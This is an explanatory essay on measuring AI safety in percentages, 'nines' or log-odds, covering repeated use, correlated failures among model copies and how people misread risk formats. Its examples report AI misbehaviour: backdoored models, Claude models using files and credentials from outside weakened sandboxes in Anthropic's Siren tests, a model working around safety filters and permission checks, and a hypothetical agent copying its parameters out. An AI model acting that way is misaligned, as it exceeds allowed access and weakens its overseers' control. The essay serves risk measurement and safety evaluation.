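Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Alan Turing and I. J. Good weighed evidence this way in their wartime codebreaking.

Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be sound or to contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a secret phrase triggers. Sound models pass a certain test 90% of the time and backdoored models pass it 9% of the time, so a pass is ten times as likely from a sound model. After one pass, the odds that the model is sound rise from 1:1 to 10:1. After it passes a second, independent and equally strong test, they rise to 100:1. The log-odds go from 0 to 1 to 2, one unit for each test. The chance of a backdoor falls from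 50% to 9.1% and then to 1%, which in nines is 0.30, 1.04 and 2.00. The tests supply equal evidence, but the first adds 0.74 nines and the second adds 0.96.

Bayes' rule also shows why a common reading of statistical significance is wrong. A result significant at the 5% level is one that chance alone would produce at most 5% of the time. Tao warns that this gives 1.3 nines against chance producing such a result, but not 1.3 nines against chance being the explanation, which also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Zamalloa-Chion's tables are easy to misread in this way because they list the "five sigma" standard of particle physics, at 6.54, next to limits on collapsing buildings. The building figures are probabilities of failure, whereas the five sigma figure is the probability that random noise alone would produce so strong a signal. The probability that an announced discovery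 is false may be much higher or lower.

Plain probabilities can be added when separate hazards can each cause harm. Someone who goes hang-gliding once (8 micromorts) and runs a marathon (7, according to Scientific American) takes on about 15 micromorts. In nines, the two risks are 5.10 and 5.15, and the combined risk is 4.82. Adding the nines would give 10.25, a risk of about 1 in 18 billion, which is far lower than the risk of either activity alone.

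The exact chance of at least one of two independent harms is q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> − q<sub>1</sub>q<sub>2</sub>. The last term is tiny when the hazards are rare but noticeable when they are common. For example, the forum post *Nines of safety* lists Toby Ord's estimates, from his book *The Precipice*, of the risk of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. They range from 1 in 10 for unaligned AI to 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together, and include 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The separate risks sum to 19%. If they were independent, the total risk would be 18%, which is 1 minus the product of the chances of avoiding each one. Ord's own total is about 1 in 6, or 17%.

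The plain sum is useful to a regulator because it is never lower than the true chance that at least one of the harms occurs, even if the hazards are not independent. Adding nines across barriers gives no similar guarantee, and the total can overstate safety if the barriers' failures are not independent.

The same forum post also contains an error that the logarithmic scale makes easy to miss. It converts the 1 in 10 risk from unaligned AI into 1.7 nines, when the right answer is 1. A risk of 1.7 nines would be 1 in 50. Few readers would overlook the difference between "1 in 50" and "1 in 10", but 1.7 looks close to 1.

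### How repetition uses up nines

A failure rate per use tells a regulator little until it is combined with the number of uses. If each use fails independently with probability q, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>

If each use fails independently with probability q, and N × q is much smaller than 1, the probability of at least one failure in N uses is close to N × q. The number of nines therefore falls by log<sub>10</sub>(N), which is one nine for ten uses and three for a thousand. Converting a daily risk to a yearly one subtracts log<sub>10</sub>(365), or about 2.6 nines.

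The rule applies to groups of people as well as to periods of time. In Tao's example, a disease that kills 2% of those infected looks survivable to one person, who has 1.7 nines of safety. If all ten members of an extended family catch it, and their chances are independent, there is an 18% probability that at least one dies, so the family has only 0.7 nines of safety.

Take a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations and has a million conversations a day. The chance of a day without failures is 0.999999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. This is 0.2 nines of reliability, but the short rule gives 6 − 6 = 0 nines, which would mean a failure was certain. The rule is inaccurate here because N × q is 1.

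| Failure rate per conversation | Expected failures a day | Chance of at least one a day | Nines a day by the short rule | True nines a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | −1 | 0.00 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 2 | 2.00 |

A probability can't have a negative number of nines, so if a calculation gives one, Tao suggests reading it as a sign that failure is very likely. The expected number of failures is then more informative, because it distinguishes ten failures a day from a thousand, while the chance of at least one rounds to 100% in both cases.

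The same calculation can also give the number of nines needed to meet a target. The chatbot would need about 6.2 nines per conversation to have even a 50% chance of a day without failures, and about 10.6 to keep the chance of any failure over a whole year below 1%.

Repetition within a single task has the same effect. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) considers an AI agent that gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task only 36.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so 0.6% of the time. A person who wants each stretch of unsupervised work to be 90% reliable would have to check the first agent every 10 steps. With one more nine per step (99.9%), they could check every 105 steps. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the slow progress from 90% to 99% to 99.9% the "march of nines", because each nine takes about as much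 engineering as the last.

A limit is incomplete without its exposure unit, because repetition changes the number. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, American highway bridges have a target of 3.63 in log-odds of safety over their lifetime and 5.51 for each year. These are the same target, because a typical bridge lasts 75 years and log<sub>10</sub>(75) is 1.88, the difference between the two numbers. The European standard for ordinary public buildings sets 5.89 for one year and 4.14 for 50 years. That gap is 1.75, close to the 1.70 that the rule predicts from log<sub>10</sub>(50). For the standard's other two classes of building, the gaps are 1.55 and 1.93, so the rule is only a rough guide, even to limits that engineers wrote for both periods.

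In Calman and Royston's medical example, regular smoking kills about 1 in 200 smokers a year, or one per street, but closer to 1 in 4 over a lifetime, or one per family. Someone who mistook the yearly figure for the lifetime figure would underestimate the lifetime risk fiftyfold.

The choice of who counts as exposed matters just as much. Ragheb (2010), in *Incidence and Likelihood Risk and Safety Indices*, imagines 10,000 skydivers of whom 20 die in a year, which is 2.7 nines. The same 20 deaths come to 7.2 nines when divided by the US population, which Ragheb takes as 300 million, and skydiving then looks safer than bee stings. An AI company could similarly report a low failure rate by dividing the number of dangerous answers about pathogens by all its conversations, most of which are about something else. Dividing by only the conversations in which someone asked about pathogens would give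 a much higher rate.

The figure can also hide differences in how people use a system. The magazine Plus calculated how far people can travel per micromort by assuming a constant risk for each form of transport. That is good enough for comparing cars with trains, but it gives a careful driver and a drunk one the same risk. Plus also looked at English hospitals, where about 135,000 people occupied a bed each day and 3,735 deaths from safety lapses were reported in a year. That is 76 micromorts per day in bed, or 4.1 nines. A week's stay lowers this by 0.8 of a nine if every day is equally risky, which is doubtful, since a patient has surgery on some days and only rests on others.

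*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) recommends counting calls to the algorithm instead of calendar time. When a service becomes more popular, the risk of failure per call stays the same but the risk per year rises, so calls are a good unit for comparing two models but a poor one for limiting total harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that a reliability figure means little without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence.

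### When failures are not independent

The repetition rule assumes that each use is independent. Tao illustrates what happens otherwise with a workforce in which trained workers never fail at a task and untrained workers always do. If 90% are trained, a randomly chosen worker has a 10% chance of failing, which is one nine. If ten different workers each do the task once, the chance of at least one failure is 65%. But if one randomly chosen worker does it ten times, the chance is still 10%, because a trained worker will succeed every time.

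On average, one task in ten fails in both cases. The failures are spread out when there are ten workers, whereas a single worker usually fails none of the tasks and occasionally fails all ten. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that at least one task fails, but much more likely that all ten do.

An individual's risk of death cannot show this difference. Hartston scored lightning at 6.7 on Paulos's index and a cataclysmic asteroid, if one struck every million years, at 6.0. If the asteroid killed everyone, a person would be about five times as likely to die from it as from lightning. But lightning killed around a dozen people in Britain every year, while the asteroid would kill nobody in almost every year.

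The chatbot with a million daily conversations could have either kind of failure. If its one in a million failures are independent, most days have none, one or two, and more than five would be very rare. If they come from a shared flaw that has a one in a million chance each day of making every conversation fail, nearly all days have no failures, but about one day in a million has a million of them. Either way, the chatbot averages one failure a day and has six nines per conversation, so a threshold written per conversation would treat the two cases alike.

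Copies of one AI model are likely to fail together because they share the same trained parameters. They differ only in their instructions and in the random choices they make as they write, so an input that misleads one copy will usually mislead the others. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats one copy can therefore use it on all of them. Human workers fail in more varied ways, since no two people have had the same education and experience.

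Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the effect. They set up simulated betting markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, traded on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.7, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Begin and colleagues converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

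N<sub>eff</sub> = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (N<sub>eff</sub>). Adding more copies barely helps because N<sub>eff</sub> can never exceed 1/ρ. Accuracy stayed roughly flat from 5 copies to 40. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy at 70.2%.

The training that makes models prefer answers people like was part of the cause. In one family of open models, the correlation rose after this training from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. Making the copies' answers more random lowered the correlation, but at high settings the copies also became less accurate.

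Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 across four model families, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their questions test common misconceptions, which many models pick up from the same web pages, so the correlation may be lower on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes. If that continues, mixing models will become less useful as they improve. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier evidence that systems built on shared components tend to wrongly exclude the same people.

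*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably exaggerate how far the models share mistakes, because error is measured as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that estimates of excess agreement depend on what the analyst assumes independent models would do, and can almost vanish under a different assumption.

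Even so, a moderate correlation is enough to ruin the addition of nines across barriers. Suppose a developer uses a second copy of a model to check the first, and each copy misses 1% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, both miss a request 0.01% of the time, which is four nines. For two barriers with the same failure rate q, the chance that both fail is

q<sup>2</sup> + ρq(1 − q)

With ρ at 0.7, that comes to 0.7%, or 2.15 nines, so the second copy adds 0.15 nines instead of two. A checker from a different model family, with ρ at 0.4, would add 0.39. These correlations come from quiz questions, and the correlation between safety failures could be higher or lower. A developer who wants to claim four nines would have to measure how often the checker fails on requests the first model missed.

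## Which safety improvements look large on each scale

Suppose four safeguards cut the failure rates of four AI systems. A regulator who ranks them by size gets a different order on each scale:

| Change in failure rate | Gain in percentage points | Gain in nines | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 90% | 9 (1st) | 0.04 (3rd) | 1.04 (1st) |
| 50% to 49% | 1 (joint 2nd) | 0.01 (4th) | 0.02 (4th) |
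| 2% to 1% | 1 (joint 2nd) | 0.30 (2nd) | 0.31 (3rd) |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 0.09 (4th) | 1.00 (1st) | 1.00 (2nd) |

The cut from 0.1% to 0.01% is the smallest in percentage points and the largest in nines. The cut from 99% to 90% is the largest in percentage points and log-odds, but in nines it is about a twenty-fourth the size of the cut to 0.01%.

Reducing the probability of failure from 99% to 90% makes failures only 1.1 times rarer, so it adds only a small fraction of a nine, but it raises the odds of safety elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. Reducing it from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the odds about tenfold, from 999:1 to 9,999:1.

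When a failure rate q falls by a small amount, the gain in nines is proportional to 1/q and the gain in log-odds to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is smallest at 50%. Compared with a small cut at 50%, a cut of the same number of percentage points at 1% counts about 50 times as much in nines and 25 times as much in log-odds. At 99%, it counts about half as much in nines and 25 times as much in log-odds.

### Claude's sandbox tests on the three scales

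Developers usually report safeguard results as percentages. Anthropic, for example, tests whether its Claude models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. In one test of more than 1,800 scenarios with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Anthropic counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 39% for Claude Mythos 5, 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

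From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, the rate fell by 35.9 percentage points, a gain of 1.10 nines or 1.30 in log-odds. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by 0.2 points, or 0.03 on both logarithmic scales. That is about four scenarios, which could easily be chance. The choice of scale hardly matters here, because all three show a large improvement between the two Mythos models and almost no difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

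It matters more in Siren, a related test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. According to Faisal, Anthropic built 26 such environments and combined them with pressures such as deadlines to make more than 1,700 scenarios. The models never had permission to leave the sandbox. Anthropic counted a "misaligned use" when a model used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

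Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The newest models, including Mythos 5.2, did it in 0.6% to 1.6%.

| Comparison | Misaligned use | Percentage points | Nines | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 to 5.1 | 25.8% to 12.7% | 13.1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 | 12.7% to between 0.6% and 1.6% | 11.1 to 12.1 | 0.90 to 1.33 | 0.95 to 1.38 |

The step from Mythos 5 to 5.1 was slightly larger than the step from 5.1 to 5.2 in percentage points, but in nines the second step was about three to four times as large as the first. A manager who wanted to reward the team behind the bigger improvement could choose either team, depending on the scale. The percentages also don't show what each team did to achieve its improvement. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models behave better, though its researchers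 suspect that training on boundaries helped.

The choice of which failure to measure affects the result more than the choice of scale. The newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios but rarely misused what they found. They have 0.5 to 0.7 nines against reaching outside and 1.8 to 2.2 nines against misaligned use. Anthropic warns that neither rate is a probability of escape in ordinary use, because the scenarios are deliberately tempting and the models ran without the safeguards in its products.

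Some of Anthropic's results can be converted into nines but not into percentage points. Models were 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside their sandbox when their instructions named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundaries. Those relative reductions are gains of 0.5 to 1.4 nines whatever the starting rate, but the change in percentage points depends on that rate.

Giving the agent a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox reduced how often it reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. Readers can't convert a cut in percentage points to nines without knowing the starting rate. A cut of 23 points would be a gain of 0.94 nines if it took a model from 26% to 3%, but only 0.21 if it took a model from 60% to 37%. If developers publish both the starting and final rates, readers can convert the result to any scale.

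Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the version of the model with stricter safeguards, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. This relative reduction is a fall of 5.5 percentage points if the older model blocked 10% of requests, but only 0.055 points if it blocked 0.1%, a change few users would notice.

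The logarithmic scales also have no finite number for a perfect score. When Anthropic combined the boundary rules, the reporting tool and an automatic check on the agent's actions, five of the six models had no misaligned uses. A model whose misaligned-use rate falls from 1.6% to 0% improves by 1.6 percentage points but by an infinite number of nines. The test doesn't support an infinite gain, because a clean result cannot show that the true rate is zero. The sixth model, Mythos 5, fell to 0.1%, a gain of 2.4 nines. That 0.1% represents one or two scenarios, and the difference between one and two is 0.3 nines.

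### The case for percentage points

The argument for percentage points is based on expected harm, which is the probability of failure times its severity. If every failure does the same damage, lowering the failure probability by one percentage point reduces expected harm by the same amount, whatever the starting probability.

Suppose each of the four systems in the ranking handles a million requests a year, and each failure costs someone $100. Cutting the failure rate from 99% to 90% prevents 90,000 failures and saves $9 million. The cuts from 50% to 49% and from 2% to 1% save $1 million each. The cut from 0.1% to 0.01% prevents 900 failures and saves $90,000. If a regulator could fund only one safeguard and chose the one that added the most nines, it would prevent a hundredth of the harm that the best choice would.

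Expected harm can also show when to stop adding safeguards. Britain's test of reasonable practicability, with the factor of 10 that ONR uses as a starting point for high risks, would require the operator of the last system to spend up to $900,000 on that safeguard. The next nine, from 0.01% to 0.001%, would save only $9,000 a year, so the operator would have to spend at most $90,000 on it. A count of nines doesn't show this difference, because each additional nine counts the same.

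An exercise in the AI Safety Book compares a rise in reliability from 98% to 99% with a rise from 62% to 63%, and calls the first about 25 times more meaningful because it adds about 25 times as many nines. But this factor doesn't measure how much harm each improvement prevents. Both prevent one failure in every hundred uses, so if the failures are wrong answers to billing questions, both improvements save customers the same amount of money.

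Two of the central claims in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are that the "expected harm" from certain kinds of misalignment is low. That wording commits Anthropic to considering both how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do.

The argument holds only if the damage per failure stays fixed, and for AI agents it is growing. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), better safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely. But Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, a level of access the company would have refused outright a year earlier.

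More reliable agents get more access, so their failures can become less likely but more damaging. In the weakened-sandbox test, the rate of using outside material fell by a factor of 12.6 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If the newer model had enough access to do 12.6 times as much damage each time, the expected harm would not have changed. Each tenfold increase in possible damage takes one more nine to offset, which is a reason to count nines even if one cares only about expected harm.

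The amount of use also has to be similar. A system that fails 99% of the time will probably have few users, whereas one that fails 0.01% of the time may have hundreds of millions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single outputs). At exactly 0.01%, a billion completions would include 100,000 such cases. One more nine would prevent 90,000 of them, as many failures as cutting the failure rate from 99% to 90% would prevent in a million requests. In percentage points, the extra nine is a gain of 0.009, which looks negligible if the amount of use is ignored.

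### The case for nines

Expected harm adds up the losses from separate failures, so it does not work for a harm that can happen only once, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of control over an AI system. The relevant measure for such a harm is the expected time until it happens. Hendrycks and Mazeika calculated that, at a constant yearly risk, each extra nine makes this time ten times longer.

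The table shows the chance of getting through 100 years without the harm, if each year's risk is independent:

| Annual risk | Expected wait | Chance of 100 years without the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.003% (about 1 in 38,000) |
| 9% | 11 years | 0.008% (about 1 in 12,000) |
| 1% | 100 years | 36.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90.5% |

Cutting the annual risk of disaster from 10% to 9% removes a full percentage point, but disaster within the century remains almost certain. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% removes slightly less, 0.9 points, but raises the chance of surviving the century from about one in three to nine in ten.

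If people can recover from the harm, the same annual probabilities rank the improvements differently. At an annual risk of 10%, there would be ten such events per century on average. At 9% there would be nine, at 1% one, and at 0.1% a tenth of one. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% therefore prevents one event per century, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% prevents 0.9, so percentage points give the right order again.

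Nines measure the benefit of a safety improvement only roughly, even when the harm is irreversible. Starting from an annual risk of 10%, the next three nines raise the chance of surviving the century by 37, 54 and 9 percentage points, so someone who cares only about the next 100 years should value the third much less than the second. The same three nines add 90, 900 and 9,000 years to the expected time before the harm occurs, so someone who gives every future year equal weight should value each nine ten times as much as the one before. A nine has a constant value only for someone who thinks every tenfold extension of the future is equally good, and few people hold exactly that view.

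The improvement also has to last. Suppose a safeguard works for one year, then the developer replaces the model and the risk returns to its old level. Cutting that year's risk from 10% to 9% multiplies the chance of surviving the century by 0.91/0.90, a relative increase of 1.1%. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the chance by 0.999/0.99, an increase of 0.9%. The first cut is again the larger one, as it is in percentage points, even though the harm is irreversible.

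This limitation is serious for AI because developers replace their models every few months. A filter fitted to one model may have no effect on the next. The survival argument applies more naturally to institutions and methods that carry over from model to model, such as an inspection regime or a training technique that keeps working as models grow more capable. These improvements are also the hardest to measure, because testing one model cannot show that its successors will be as safe.

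### The case for log-odds

An improvement has the same size in log-odds whether an analyst counts successes or failures, but its size in nines depends on that choice. This can cause trouble when people disagree about which outcome is bad.

Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities its models could find again. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. A company that wants to repair its software would count each missed vulnerability as a failure. From Opus to Mythos, that failure rate falls from 18.7% to 10.4%, a gain of 0.25 nines. Someone worried about criminals using the model would count each vulnerability found as a failure, and that rate rises from 81.3% to 89.6%, a loss of 0.04 nines. The change in nines is about six times as large for the company, although both are using the same test result.

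In log-odds, the change is 0.30 from either point of view, and only the sign differs. Percentage points are also symmetric, with a change of 8.3 points either way. But they give a change near certainty no more weight than an equal change in the middle of the range, whereas log-odds spread out both ends.

Relative figures have the same weakness as nines. Pogorelec describes the result as a 10.2% relative increase in vulnerabilities found, but it is also a 44% decrease in vulnerabilities missed.

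The other argument for log-odds comes from statistics. To study how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome, researchers often use logistic regression, a model in which each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Its predictions always stay between 0% and 100%. Adding or subtracting percentage points can give a rate outside that range. The step from Mythos 5 to 5.1 cut misaligned use by 13.1 points to 12.7%, and a second cut of the same size would leave a failure rate of −0.4%. Subtracting a fixed number of nines multiplies the failure rate, which can push it above 100%. If a new type of attack quadrupled every failure rate, an AI model that failed 39% of the time would fail 156% of the time. If the attack quadrupled the odds of failure instead, the rate would rise to 72%.

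Logistic regression also helps when tests differ in difficulty. Suppose a safeguard multiplies the odds of safety by ten, a gain of one unit of log-odds. The failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% on easy tests, from 50% to 9% on medium tests, and from 99% to 91% on very hard ones. The gain in log-odds is the same on all three, but the gains in percentage points are 0.9, 41 and 8, so a reader could easily conclude that the safeguard works only on medium tests.

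Real safeguards may have less consistent effects. Anthropic's boundary rules cut one model's rate of reaching outside the sandbox to 32% of its original value and another's to 4%. Independent barriers add in nines rather than in log-odds. A constant shift in log-odds is more plausible for a change to the model itself, such as extra training, than for a filter that blocks a fixed share of whatever reaches it, but a developer has to check this against test results.

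The main weakness of log-odds is that a system can show a large improvement while still failing nearly every time. A filter that used to miss 99% of attacks and now misses 90% has gained 1.04 units, slightly more than one that went from missing 0.1% to 0.01%. But if attempts are independent, an attacker can undo the whole improvement by trying twice, because the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup>, which is 99% again. A system that goes from 9,999 failures in 10,000 to 9,990 also gains a full unit, so a regulator who required "an improvement of one unit of log-odds" would have to accept it.

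A research funder might still want to reward progress from almost no successes to one in ten, because it can be the earliest sign that a method works. Measured in nines, this progress would be nearly invisible. Giving credit for it is a problem only when someone uses that credit to decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

### When each argument holds

The expected-harm argument holds when people can recover from each failure, failures do about the same damage, and the systems get similar use. Wrong refunds from a customer-service chatbot are a good example. The survival argument holds when a single failure is irreversible, the risk returns every year, and the improvement lasts when the model changes. The argument for log-odds holds when a developer wants to estimate a safeguard's effect across tests of different difficulty and has checked that this effect is roughly constant in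 log-odds.

One system can meet more than one of these descriptions. If an agent leaves its sandbox and reads a stray configuration file, its operator can usually repair the damage, and a count of such cases is a fair measure of the harm. If the agent copies its own trained parameters to an outside server, they may be impossible to recover, and the number of years before that happens matters more. A regulator would need to limit the two separately, because a fall in a single rate of "misaligned use" could come from fewer stray file reads or from fewer irreversible copies of the parameters.

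## How people read risks written in different formats

Legislators, officials and the public have to read a threshold. Experiments show that people judge the same risk differently when it is written in a different format, and that many readers, including scientists who use logarithmic scales at work, misread them. Most of these experiments concern medicine or the COVID-19 pandemic. None of those described here tested how people read a number of nines or a safety rating in log-odds.

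### Relative and absolute reductions

A cut in failures from 2% to 1% is a relative reduction of 50% but an absolute reduction of one percentage point. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 35 studies of how patients and health professionals respond to different formats. On average, people thought a reduction was larger, and were more willing to adopt the treatment, when they saw the relative figure rather than the absolute one. The review found no difference between professionals and the public, so expertise may not protect officials from this effect either. Relative figures can also make a small absolute increase in risk sound alarming, as in Britain's contraceptive pill scare.

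Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality and were unsure whether relative figures help people make decisions that fit their values. None of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards.

A gain in nines is also a relative figure, but the experiments don't show whether "0.3 of a nine" would impress people as much as "half the risk".

Akl and colleagues also found that people understand screening tests better from natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, than from percentages. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 conversations are dangerous, and a monitor flags 9 of them along with 50 safe ones. Readers can easily see that only 9 of the 59 flagged conversations are dangerous, which would be much harder to see if they were told that 1% of conversations are dangerous and that the monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags about 5% of the rest. A randomised trial by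 Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, also favoured natural frequencies for explaining the benefits of statins, which lower cholesterol.

### "1 in 200" and "5 in 1,000"

People can also misjudge risks written as counts. *The 1-in-X effect on the subjective assessment of medical probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) reports seven experiments, which found that a risk of "1 in 200" seemed bigger and more alarming than the equal risk of "5 in 1,000". Adding a verbal analogy did not help, but the effect disappeared when people saw an icon array, a grid of small symbols with the affected cases marked.

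Later work found a smaller effect. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive evidence on a smaller-than-you-think phenomenon*, pooled their own five studies with the earlier ones, totaling 1,131 people. The average difference was 0.42 standard deviations. This means a typical person who saw "1 in X" rated the risk higher than about two-thirds of the people who saw the other format. People who were good with numbers were just as susceptible.

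The format can also change decisions. *1-in-X bias* (2018) reports five experiments with 975 adults, in which "1 in X" made people overestimate risks more and affected their health choices. In *The effect of the 1‐in‐X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2024), people chose between a sure loss and a gamble. The 1-in-X format could lead them to pick the option that was worse on average, but this effect vanished when the gap between the options grew.

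Outside medicine, *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (Dickson, Espa and colleagues, 2024) tested 534 residents of Trento, Italy. One group read that immigrants had gone from 1 per 40 inhabitants to 1 per 15, and the other read that they had gone from 2.5% to 6.6%. In the first group, 76.5% rated the increase "high" or "very high", compared with 54.1% in the second. This gap may overstate the effect, because Dickson and colleagues split the answers at the point on the five-point scale that made the gap largest.

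One explanation is that people look at whichever number changes. When a risk rises from 1 in 40 to 1 in 15, the denominator changes by 25, but the percentage changes by only about 4 percentage points. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) offers evidence for a different explanation, that people find "1 in X" easier to picture.

If people do look at the number that changes, the choice of format could matter a great deal for AI safety. An improvement from 1 failure in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the denominator by 9,000, lowers the failure rate by 0.09 percentage points and adds one nine. It might then seem huge when written as "1 in 10,000" and slight when written as a percentage or in nines, though none of these studies tested that.

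A fixed denominator prevents some mistakes, because people more often misjudge which of two risks is larger when the denominators differ. For this reason, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, wrote flood risks as "1 in X" in their first experiment but put every risk over 500 in their second. The micromort also has a fixed denominator, since it states every risk of death in millionths.

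### Words

Sutherland and colleagues cite a case in which intelligence analysts read "serious possibility" as anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Two officials could therefore approve the same sentence about an AI system while one thinks the harm will probably happen and the other thinks it probably won't. People could disagree in a similar way about Anthropic's "very unlikely".

A rough estimate can look precise when written as a number. Sutherland and colleagues consider vague words the greater danger, but they still want assessors to state how uncertain their numbers are.

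### Logarithmic graphs

Most research on how people read logarithms uses graphs. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, such as 0 to 10 and 10 to 20. On a logarithmic axis, they represent equal multiples, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100.

Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. Each ecologist saw graphs with either linear or logarithmic axes, chosen at random. On the overall measure, 93% read the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic ones. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%.

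These scientists' own journals are full of such graphs. In *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, Menge adds that the ecologists' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to how well they understood them, and that age and career stage made no difference. A journal had rejected an earlier version of the study partly because a referee misread one of its axes, taking distances of 1 to 100 metres for 10<sup>1</sup> to 10<sup>100</sup>. A regulator who asks officials whether they are comfortable with a logarithmic unit will therefore learn little about whether they can use it.

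The public had similar difficulty with logarithmic graphs during the pandemic. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) describes an April 2020 experiment in which 2,074 US residents saw a graph of American deaths from COVID-19 with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. They were then asked in which of two six-day periods deaths had increased more. The regression results imply that about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. For an invented disease, which people could not have read about in the news, the figures were about 92% and 10%.

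The question favoured the linear graph because it was about the number of extra deaths, which a linear axis shows as height. A logarithmic axis makes it easier to see whether the relative growth rate is rising or falling, because steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that logarithmic graphs helped people anticipate how an epidemic would grow, at least at growth rates of around 31%. But when Romano and colleagues asked for a forecast of deaths a week ahead, the linear group did better again, with about 41% giving an accurate forecast, compared with 30% of the logarithmic group.

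Whether the axis changes people's views on policy is less clear. Before adjusting for other answers, Romano and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in worry about the health crisis, support for closing businesses or willingness to wear masks. After adjusting, they found that the linear group was more worried and wanted businesses to stay closed about 15 days longer, yet supported the closures less strongly and was less willing to wear masks. These results are weak evidence because one of the adjustments was for how well people understood the graph, which depended on which graph they saw. Adjusting for something affected by the type of graph can create differences that the type of graph did not cause.

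Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found no effect of graph scale on policy views. They showed 2,500 Canadians a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph, and support for staying at home was essentially the same in all three groups. More than half of the sample already gave the strongest possible support, which left little room for a graph to raise it. They did not test whether people understood the graphs.

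### From graphs to single numbers

The graph experiments apply only partly to a limit of "five nines", because it has no slope or curve to misread. Two other studies are more relevant.

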